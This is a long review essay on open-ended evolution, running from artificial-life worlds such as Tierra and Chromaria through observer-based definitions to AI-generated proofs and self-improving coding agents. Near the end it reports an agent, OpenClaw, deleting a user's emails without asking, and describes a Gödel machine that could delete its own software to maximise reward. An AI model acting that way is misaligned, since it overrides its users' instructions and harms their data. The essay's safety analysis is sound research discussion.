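Some artificial worlds have since passed the test, which raised doubts about the test itself. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), built a series of toy models, the last of which achieved unbounded activity. He called their success "underwhelming" and concluded that there must be more to open-ended evolution. Alastair Channon's Geb, a grid world whose organisms have evolving neural networks, also passed. Yet Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, say that no scientist has suggested that any system matches nature's ability to generate new forms. *Evolved Open-Endedness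 in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still rates the activity statistics as the best test available, though few researchers use them. It adds that they do not distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that don't.

### What has to keep going

Part of the trouble is that researchers define open-ended evolution differently. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions going back to the 1990s. Tim Taylor (1999) required that new forms keep evolving instead of "grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues (2008) required that complexity be able to increase indefinitely. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry required only that the number of possible types far exceed the number of individuals.

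That last definition is too easy to meet, because a system can have room for novelty that evolution never finds. Tierra has about $10^{120}$ possible programs of the ancestor's length, vastly more than any computer could hold, yet it stopped producing novelty.

Soros and Stanley, following Standish, argue that continuing novelty requires growing complexity. Only so many organisms are possible at any given level of complexity, so a process that never ends must use them up and move on to more complex ones. This is correct for a process that never ends, but it has little bearing on any actual run, since nothing could work through $10^{120}$ programs in the lifetime of the universe.

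*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) followed digital cells that can form multicellular groups through 101 three-hour sessions and described ten distinct body forms. The appearance of these forms was only loosely related to measured complexity and fitness, and novelty, complexity and adaptation sometimes went in different directions.

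A 2015 workshop in York gave up on finding a single test for open-endedness and listed several kinds instead. Packard and colleagues revised the list after a later meeting in Tokyo. Their version has four things that a system might keep generating: interesting new kinds of entities and interactions; evolvability, meaning that organisms get better at evolving; major transitions of the sort that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described; and "semantic evolution", in which the meanings of things change. For example, a keyword's meaning can change when people combine it with new keywords. One system can show several of these at once. The group could not agree on the best way to draw up the list and expected something better to replace it.

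They admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but they could not simply drop it. Arend Hintze built a very simple system that produces new entities for ever, and although no two are the same, they are statistically very much alike. One way round this is to let a learning algorithm decide. Mark Bedau and colleagues applied one to the stream of human patents, and counted a new cluster of inventions as interesting if the algorithm could detect it. (Edward Hughes and colleagues have since built an observer into the definition itself.)

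### A program that only counts

Requiring growing complexity as well as novelty does not rule out a program that just prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Suppose we measure each number by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. There are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits, so fewer than $2^k$ numbers can have a complexity below $k$. Once the counting program has printed $2^k$ numbers, at least one must have a complexity of $k$ or more. This is true for every $k$, so the complexity of the numbers it prints has no bound.

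The highest complexity reached grows slowly. The first million numbers must include one with a complexity of at least 19 bits, and the first trillion one with at least 39. Even so, a simple counting program satisfies the definition, although the only new information in each number is how long the program has been running. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove that any computable system with infinitely many different states satisfies the definition under this and similar measures.

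A proposed stronger version requires complexity to keep growing and never fall back very far. The counting program fails this test because it keeps reaching round numbers. A one followed by a million zeros is enormous, but a very short program can print it, so its complexity is low.

They also change how they measure complexity. A long series of coin tosses has no structure, but its Kolmogorov complexity is high because nothing shorter than the series will reproduce it. One of their alternatives, sophistication, divides the shortest description of an object into a program that captures its pattern and data that fills in the rest, and counts only the program. A series of coin tosses is nearly all data, so its sophistication is low.

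### Open-endedness and undecidability

With these definitions, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that strong open-endedness requires a kind of unpredictability. They call a system evolving in a changing environment adapted at a given moment if a short program could compute the environment from the system's state. In the case they study, the system is adapted infinitely often.

Suppose a program could calculate every time at which the system is adapted. We could then describe the millionth adapted state by saying "run the system until adaptation number one million". The instructions are the same for every adapted state, and only the number changes. Infinitely many numbers have no pattern and are therefore pure data. The sophistication of the corresponding states can be only slightly higher than that of the fixed instructions. The system's sophistication would keep falling back to this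 low level forever, so the system would not be strongly open-ended. If a system is strongly open-ended, then, no program can calculate when it will be adapted. This makes the question undecidable, like the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

The theorem gives a requirement for strongly open-ended systems but doesn't show how to build one, and a system can easily be unpredictable without being inventive. It also assumes infinitely many possible states, which no real computer has. The paper's example of a system that qualifies comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whose digital organisms are programs that compete to name ever larger numbers. No computer could run the paper's version, because that would require solving the halting problem. The paper suggests that the biosphere may be similar, since we can't know that a species will keep adapting and can only tell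 when it has failed. The proof does not depend on this analogy.

### Open-endedness in a finite world

A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states. If its rules are fixed and it receives no outside input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself exactly. So no such machine can meet a literal requirement for endless novelty.

In 2017 Alyssa Adams and colleagues gave a definition of open-ended evolution that finite systems can meet. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) applies it to elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A row of ten cells has 1,024 possible patterns, so on its own it must start to repeat within 1,024 steps. To meet the definition, part of a larger system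 must show both "unbounded evolution", which means going longer without repeating than an isolated system of its size could, and "innovation", which means following a path that no isolated system of that kind would follow.

An isolated row can never qualify. But suppose we connect it to a second row of ten cells and let the first row's rule depend on the current patterns of both. The first row can then return to an old pattern and do something new, because the second row has changed in the meantime. Together the rows have 1,048,576 possible patterns, so the pair must start to repeat within that many steps, which makes "unbounded" a misleading word for this. The definition also doesn't require any individual pattern to be more complex than earlier ones.

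Adams and colleagues compared three ways of letting the rules change over time. All three could produce open-ended behaviour by this standard. Rules that depended on the system's own state did best, and only those kept working well as the systems grew.

In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) addressed both this result and the link with undecidability. A random Boolean network is a set of randomly wired on-off switches. Each switch has a table of rules that determines its next state from the states of the switches connected to it. Biologists use such networks as simple models of genes that turn each other on and off. A network with fixed rules eventually settles into a cycle of states, which can represent a type of cell.

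López-Díaz and colleagues wanted to reward networks that settle into one cycle for a while and then leave it for another. Their score over $T$ steps is

$$\Omega(T) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_j d_j k_j$$

where $k_j$ is the length of the $j$th cycle and $d_j$ is the time the network spends there. A network that stays in one cycle has a score that shrinks towards zero as $T$ increases. So does one that jumps about at random, because it never stays anywhere.

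López-Díaz and colleagues ran 1,000 networks of 100 switches for a million steps at each wiring density they tested, and then gave the same networks various kinds of changeable rules. Randomly mutating the rules did poorly because it destroyed the cycles. Occasionally changing from one complete set of rules to another worked best in sparse, uniform networks, but scored almost nothing in networks with uneven wiring and irregular timing. In densely wired networks of both kinds, rules that check the states of other switches before taking effect worked best. The researchers conclude that dependence on the system's state is "necessary but not sufficient", and that the right mechanism depends on the wiring.

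Their evidence for "necessary" is weaker than it sounds, because in the method that did best in sparse networks, both the timing of each switch and the next set of rules are random. A network that spends 1,000 steps in one cycle of ten states also scores 0.01, the same as one that spends 500 steps in each of two such cycles, so a high score may reflect long cycles rather than a variety of them. López-Díaz and colleagues present the score as a diagnostic for runs of limited length, and show that it tends to zero in any finite network as the run gets longer. The experiment does provide evidence that the form of the randomness matters. Occasional switches between complete sets of rules gave some networks time to settle into cycles, whereas constant mutation of individual rules did not.

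### Soros and Stanley's four conditions

L. B. Soros and Kenneth Stanley approached the problem from the other end and asked what a world would need in order to be open-ended. They proposed four conditions, all of which Earth meets:

- Organisms must do something non-trivial before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to build and maintain the means of copying themselves.
- New organisms must create new ways of meeting that requirement. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
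- Organisms must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- Nothing in the way the system represents organisms may limit how large and complex they can become.

The list leaves out any overall measure of fitness. Soros and Stanley think that ranking organisms can block promising paths, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to more. They also think that no human designer could write a list of tasks rich enough to last forever, so the organisms have to set challenges for one another. If they are right, Avida's rewards can only delay the point at which it stops producing anything new.

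To test the idea, they built a world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes, each with a neural network of up to 30,448 connections. A creature starts at the centre of the world and gets one chance to plant itself in a place whose colours roughly match its own. If it succeeds, it will eventually reproduce. Its body stays where it is, so creatures with new colours give others new places to plant themselves.

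Soros and Stanley did twenty runs of 50,000 reproductions each, in two differently coloured worlds. In half of the runs, they prevented the creatures from seeing each other. Those creatures could use only the coloured borders and white background that were there at the start, which violates the condition about creating new opportunities. The creatures spread out and diversified in every normal run and in none of the restricted runs. In one world, the variance of the creatures' paths averaged 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in restricted runs. In the other, the averages were 1,579 and 625.

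This is a clean experiment with a rather unsurprising result, since the restriction removed most of the places where a creature might plant. It tested only one of the four conditions, and it measured variety in behaviour, which is easier to achieve than variety that never stops growing. It is useful mainly because it compares two sets of rules over runs of the same length.

### More computing power or different rules

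If artificial worlds ran dry only because they were small and short-lived, then faster computers would fix them. Some evidence supports this explanation. Standish's Tierra run was short by his own account, and Chromaria's 50,000 reproductions are very few, since a single bacterium that divides every twenty minutes can have more descendants than that in under six hours. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, accept that experiments impose unnatural limits on time and space, and look for ways to speed up evolution within them.

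The best evidence that a larger world helps comes from Geb. Packard and colleagues report that when Channon increased the size of the world and the maximum number of neurons per organism together, the most complex organisms became more complex. But their complexity rose only with the logarithm of whichever limit was lower. If making both ten times larger adds one unit of complexity, making them a thousand times larger adds three. Enlarging the world alone would soon stop helping.

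More recent work shows that self-copying programs can arise from random interaction alone. In *Computational Life* (2024), researchers at Google and the University of Chicago filled several simple computing environments with random programs that could modify themselves and each other. None of the programs could copy itself at first, and there was no measure of fitness, but self-copying programs tended to appear, and increasingly complex behaviour followed. The rules of the environment still made a difference. In one very small programming language, self-copying programs were possible, but the researchers never saw any arise.

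Giving an artificial world a larger space of possibilities may only delay the point at which it stops producing new things. Packard and colleagues describe a common design in which evolution starts in a small part of a very large space and keeps producing new things until it has exhausted the space. They contrast this with evolution that enlarges the space itself, as they believe life does.

In other worlds, the rules impose a limit that a longer run would not remove. Standish found one in Ecolab, his simulated ecosystem, which can sustain fewer connections between species as the number of species grows. He argues that diversity could grow without limit only if some process kept pruning the food web. When Avida's designers, Adami's group, added a sequence of arithmetic tasks to its environment, the organisms became more complex over time.

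A richer environment is not always enough, though. Ray built a version of Tierra that could spread across the Internet, hoping the network's natural complexity would set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared. His team got programs to remain multicellular despite mutations, but the programs' complexity had not grown by the time Standish reviewed the work.

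Most of the researchers who built these worlds concluded that the worlds needed better rules. Soros and Stanley think something besides time is probably missing. Packard and colleagues wrote in 2019 that life's degree of open-endedness was still out of reach, and that nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to engineer it. These researchers could still be underestimating the effect of scale, because none of these worlds has had anything like the time and space that life has had on Earth.

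## Open-endedness as judged by an observer

Packard and colleagues had trouble with the word "interesting" because what is interesting depends on the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), makes that dependence part of its definition. It defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the system keeps surprising that observer and the observer keeps learning from it.

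In this definition, an "artifact" is anything a system produces that an observer can inspect, such as an organism, a program, a game strategy or a proof. The observer predicts the next artifacts and can be a person, an animal or another program. The definition does not mention evolution, so unlike Soros and Stanley's conditions, it also applies to a chess program or a research laboratory.

### Novelty and learnability

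Novelty requires that, for an observer who stops learning at some moment, every artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that the more artifacts an observer has seen, the better they can predict the ones still to come.

In symbols, let $\ell(t,T)$ be the loss, a number for how badly the observer predicts the artifact made at time $T$ after seeing only the artifacts up to time $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over chance. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is some $T'$ later still for which

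$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if, whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, but each paper the student reads makes the later ones easier to predict. Whether a series is open-ended also depends on who observes it. A mouse watching someone design ever better aircraft would find every design new and learn nothing. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them all and find nothing new. Only an observer in between, such as an engineering student, would find the series open-ended.

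A television that shows random noise is not open-ended. Suppose each pixel is black or white with equal chance, scored as 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared error. Once the observer has learned this, the best guess for any pixel is 0.5 and the loss is always 0.25. A picture shown a year from now is no harder to predict than the next one, so there is no novelty.

Suppose someone keeps switching the television to another arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch can surprise the observer, but the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one, so the system is not learnable. Requiring both novelty and learnability excludes both televisions, while requiring only endless novelty would not.

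### A random walk passes

The definition does not exclude all randomness, though, as a simple test shows. Start a counter at 0 and toss a coin at every step, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The observer predicts that the counter will stay at the last value seen, and the loss is the squared error. No other prediction does better on average, because moves up and down are equally likely. The moves are also independent, so each one adds exactly 1 to the average squared error, and

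$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = T - t$$

An observer who stopped watching at step 100 has an average loss of 10 for step 110 and 100 for step 200. The loss keeps growing for later steps, so the walk is novel. An observer who watched until step 190 has an average loss of only 10 for step 200, so the walk is also learnable. The walk meets both conditions forever without producing anything creative, because further watching shows the observer only the counter's latest position and nothing more about how it works.

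A system can meet both conditions for ever while everything about it stays within narrow bounds. Suppose the counter halves its value before each coin toss, so that it can never get further than 2 from zero. For an observer who predicts as well as possible, the average loss is 1 for the next step, 1.25 for the one after and 1.3125 for the third, and it rises towards 4/3 without reaching it. Later values are always harder to predict, though by less and less, and each new observation still improves the predictions.

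Hughes and colleagues can reply that the observer chooses the loss. In their view, the interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer wants to predict. An observer who cared about the counter's moves, and not its position, would guess 0 and have a loss of 1 every time, so would find the random walk no more interesting than the television.

This reply works for the random walk but not in general. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and judge something else. So the observer may not pick a loss because it excludes random walks. Whichever feature the observer picks, there could be a system in which that feature follows a random walk. If the size of the counter's moves followed a random walk, for example, an observer who scores moves would have to call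 the counter open-ended.

The alternative version of the definition, which replaces the loss with the number of bits needed to record an artifact, has the same problem. An observer who has just seen the counter needs one bit on average to record its next value, and about 4.4 bits to record its value a hundred steps later. The definition is useful only with a good loss, and it gives little help in choosing one. Someone must still say what is interesting, but now in describing the observer rather than the system.

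### AdA and AlphaGo

No one can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues distinguish infinite open-endedness, which lasts over any length of time, from finite open-endedness, which lasts until a particular date. Strictly speaking, no finite record can meet the novelty condition, because some artifact in it must be the hardest to predict, with nothing harder after it, so the finite version makes sense only as a description of a trend.

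Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. The training favoured tasks from which AdA could learn most at the time. As training went on, AdA could handle more tasks it had never practised, including harder ones, and an observer trying to predict its behaviour would have kept seeing new abilities. After about a month, the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. They think that with ten times as much compute, AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended.

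AdA's world was far richer than Tierra's, but it eventually stopped producing novelty, much as Tierra's had. The designers could have delayed this plateau with a larger network or a larger set of tasks, since both made the agent more versatile, but not with extra training time alone.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is their main example of a system that is open-ended but narrow. The artifacts are its policies, the successive strategies it followed during training. These are novel to human experts because they include winning moves that professionals would rarely play. They are also learnable, since people who study AlphaGo's games do better against it. Even so, AlphaGo kept finding policies that beat players who had studied the earlier ones.

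AlphaGo plays only one board game, so practice against itself could not lead it to a discovery in chemistry. Hughes and colleagues add that people find its strategies novel and learnable largely because people invented the game.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play and predicted only AlphaGo's score against it would never find a new policy novel. An average player would be surprised at first but would later stop learning, because the moves would have become too strange to imitate. Open-endedness also does not guarantee that a system has explored everything. Other researchers found strategies that beat programs like AlphaGo and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

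Like chess, Go has a best possible player. AlphaGo may remain open-ended to human observers for as long as they watch it, but it cannot keep finding stronger policies forever.

### Whether superintelligence has to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People and societies build up knowledge and technology by open-ended invention. An AI that outdid people across the board would have to outdo them at this too, so it would have to be open-ended.

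Hughes and colleagues support this with a practical argument about data. Developers were starting to run short of high-quality text, and they expected that training ever larger models on fixed datasets would soon bring diminishing returns. People seldom write down the whole process of discovery, including the guesses, failures and corrections. Hughes and colleagues concede that a dataset sufficient for superintelligence could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could assemble it efficiently beforehand. A system would have to gather much of the data by experiment, as scientists do.

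The argument supports finite open-endedness at most, because its definition of superhuman intelligence sets a level of ability. A machine better than people at research would almost certainly discover things, but it could reach that level, make a thousand discoveries and then make no more.

Learnability is the more problematic requirement. Hughes and colleagues say that reaching superintelligence requires artifacts that are novel and learnable for a human observer. They also say that a system would stop being open-ended for people if its products became too complex for people to follow. Such a system might be more intelligent than one we could follow, so being open-ended for us can't be essential to superintelligence. It may well be essential to a superintelligence that we could use and supervise, which they argue separately.

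The converse, that an open-ended system must be or become superintelligent, does not follow. AlphaGo is a counterexample, and so is the coin-tossing counter. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) imagine an agent that learns to solve an endless variety of mazes while its memory keeps growing. It would score highly on measures of novelty but could never do anything except solve mazes. They conclude that novelty and capability are in general unrelated. Evidence that an AI system keeps producing new things therefore does not show that it is becoming more capable, let alone without limit.

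### From the models of 2024 to the proofs of 2026

Hughes and colleagues judged that the large language models of 2024 were not open-ended because developers had trained them on fixed collections of data. A model can learn such a collection only if the data has patterns, and an observer who learned the same patterns would eventually find the model's output no more novel than the noisy television.

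Most people would not notice, because they forget. Someone who read Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty would keep being surprised and learning until their memory was full. After that, they would reach the chain rule having forgotten what a derivative was, and could no longer learn from what they read. On a narrow subject, the reader would run out of articles.

They allowed for two exceptions. Developers retrain models on new data, some of which comes from the models' interactions with the world. A model could also combine ideas in new ways if something outside it checked which combinations were valid. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language.

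On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results by AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, almost certainly no fast program can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning an error-correcting code, and called the construction "alien craziness". Moshkovitz was about as well qualified as an observer could be, and she had not foreseen the method.

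However, she had always believed the conjecture was true. Three weeks earlier, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published a weaker relative of it, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026). An observer who predicted only which statements were true would have found the result much less novel than one who predicted how the proof would go.

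Other results were surprising in themselves. The October release answered a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. In late November OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers grows essentially as $n^{9/4}$. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had not expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

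The permanent is a good case for comparing successive artifacts. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products that can be made by taking one entry from each row and column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which makes it far easier to compute. The permanent of an $n \times n$ table can always be rewritten as the determinant of a larger $m \times m$ table, and mathematicians wanted to know how large $m$ has to be. Before October, the best proven minimum grew as $n^2$. OpenAI's October release raised it to $n^3$.

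Anthropic proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI proved it later the same day. The conjecture is that no circuit with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that, as a consequence, $m$ must grow at least as fast as $\exp(c(\log n)^{4/3})$ for some constant $c$, which eventually overtakes every fixed power of $n$. Someone who had seen the minimum go from $n^2$ to $n^3$ and stopped reading in early October would have found the November result much harder to predict than another small improvement. This is what the novelty condition requires, though only over a few weeks.

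The evidence for learnability is mixed. The day after the October release, people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help, and used OpenAI's own model to piece together claims scattered through it. Levent Alpöge obtained the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from Anthropic's models in November, and it came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

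In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight and that these proofs have not. Whether to call them proofs is a question about language, since the theorems are true either way. But if people could never get insight from the proofs, the systems would be closer, for human observers, to the television with the remote control than to AlphaGo.

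There are signs that people can learn from what AI systems produce. Quanta Magazine reports that in May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and that mathematicians substantially improved on the counterexample within weeks. In November three computer scientists published a fast method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They said AI had generated the main ideas, which they then checked and simplified.

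Within a day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Aaronson could outline them. Both proofs compress something in an elaborate way and finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". He admitted that he understood little else, and wrote the next day that understanding the new solutions might take years.

Learnability also depends on whether anyone explains what the AI produces. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants mathematicians to get as much academic credit for a compelling new explanation as they used to get for a new proof. If they did, an AI's proofs might become more learnable without any change in the AI.

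The 2024 verdict no longer describes what AI can produce. The novelty is plain to expert human observers, and people have learned from several of the results. But these results span about six months, and the companies chose what to publish and when. The results also came from several models, which the companies kept replacing. It is unknown whether any one of those models would keep surprising mathematicians for years without further training. So far, the system that looks open-ended is a larger one that includes the companies' researchers and their growing supply of chips.

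### Whether anyone can measure it

Some researchers doubt that any test of this kind can work. In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024) argue that an open-ended system will eventually do something that the current model of its behaviour doesn't cover, and that any measure based on that model will therefore miss. For example, a record of how fast Tierra's programs copied themselves would not have shown what was new about the parasites.

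Stepney and Hickinbotham tried several measures of open-endedness on eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are small programs. In these runs, parasites and their hosts kept finding new ways to compete. The *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that general measures were useful at first, but that measures designed for the particular innovations that had appeared were also needed. Stepney and Hickinbotham think researchers should concentrate on understanding the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of trying to measure it.

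Hughes and colleagues reply that once we fix the observer, the question has an objective answer. An experimenter can test how well people predict a system, or use a language model as the judge. They also suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions all came to resemble Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction on which AIXI is based.

This answers the complaint that open-endedness is subjective. Stepney and Hickinbotham, however, object that a fixed observer with a fixed loss tracks only certain features, and the next important innovation may be in a feature that the loss ignores. Agreement among ideal observers would not help much either, because if they all scored the coin-tossing counter by its position, they would all agree that it was open-ended.

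### Why novelty makes behaviour hard to foresee

Whether or not novelty can be measured, it makes open-ended systems unpredictable by definition, which complicates safety. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) derives this from the definition of open-endedness. With many common losses, a higher loss means that the observer thought the artifact less likely. The novelty condition then implies that, whenever an observer makes a forecast, the system will later produce artifacts to which that forecast gave ever lower probability. Better engineering can't remove this unpredictability without also removing the novelty.

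A safety inspection is a forecast of this kind. An inspector may estimate that the harm a system's products could do is below an acceptable threshold, but that estimate is based on the products seen so far, and later ones may be different. Sheth and colleagues conclude that passing an inspection once doesn't show that a system will stay safe.

The conclusion is sensible, but the derivation shows less than it may seem to, because the definition covers only the features that the loss scores. Someone who can't predict AlphaGo's next strategy can still be sure that it will only play Go. The position of a random counter is also unpredictable but harmless. To foresee danger, an inspector needs to predict only the harmful features, and limits on what a system can reach may keep those features predictable even when its ideas are not. Sheth and colleagues recommend such limits, along with repeated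 inspection.

The real-life example is also weaker than the mathematics. An AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it condensed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. This was dangerous and hard to foresee, but it happened because the agent had lost the instruction, not because it had invented something.

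## Programs built to keep improving themselves

A program that rewrites itself needs a rule for which changes to keep. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, keeps a change only if it can prove that the change helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers built and ran in 2025, tries each change and measures the result.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements in a formal system can refer to the system itself. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function. The utility function is a formula for how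 well the machine is doing, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher works through possible rewrites together with possible proofs, looking for a theorem that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes searching for longer, so a rewrite has to beat waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given the axioms, the resources and the original proof searcher. A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, so the machine can improve how it improves itself.

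Some of these proofs are easy. Suppose a small change would double the speed of one part of the proof searcher, and making it would take up almost none of the machine's lifetime. The machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating its total expected reward, because it only has to show which option is better.

The machine has to ignore any change it can't prove helpful, even a good one. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving the value of most changes to an AI system is impossible in practice. In their example, a new tool for running tests might help an AI agent that writes code or might confuse it. The result depends on the task and on how developers trained the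 underlying model, and nobody has axioms from which to prove it.

A Gödel machine can improve by its own standard while becoming less intelligent. Schmidhuber notes that if its surroundings reward it for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It can change its standard only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one.

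### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests. Their system consists of coding agents, each with a language model and a scaffold, which is the code around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. An agent can rewrite its scaffold but not its model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and the editing tool could only show or replace a whole file.

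The system keeps an archive that at first contains only this agent. Each of 80 rounds then produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
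5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working offspring has a weight of 0.1. One that solves 30% and has none has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. The idea resembles Soros and Stanley's argument against ranking organisms, that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to more.

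Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench, where an agent fixes real problems in existing software, and on Polyglot, where it writes short programs in several languages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the first agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

On Polyglot, the share of tasks solved rose from 14% to 38% for the 50 used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% for the full set. The search probably favoured agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks. The tasks were not unusually easy, since the first agent did about equally well on both sets.

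The improvements were ordinary software engineering. Later agents could view particular lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They tried again if their first attempt changed no source code, or made several attempts and used another model to select one. The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people. OpenHands solved 51% of the same tasks with the same model.

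Some of these gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original scaffold. But the best Polyglot scaffold raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### What self-modification and the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by running versions with one part removed or changed, a method called ablation. In one version, the first agent did all the rewriting, even after better agents joined the archive. Another had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always picked the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

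| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Highest scorer always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

Most of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench did not depend on self-modification, since the score still rose 19 points when the first agent made all the changes. Letting improved agents do the rewriting added the other 11 points, which is the part that fits the idea of recursive self-improvement.

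The archive mattered more. Without it, one bad change became the starting point for everything that followed, and the score rose by only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. Even the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents.

The clearest sign that the agents got better at modifying themselves is that more of the new agents they produced could still edit code. In the full system, about 41 of the 80 new agents could, compared with 26 of 80 when the first agent made all the changes.

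The evidence is still limited. The 10-point advantage of self-modification on Polyglot amounts to five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the two reduced versions, one without self-modification and one without an archive. Each reduced version cost about $10,000 to run on SWE-bench, and the full system cost more than twice as much. For the same money, the version without self-modification could have run longer, though its gains had already tapered off.

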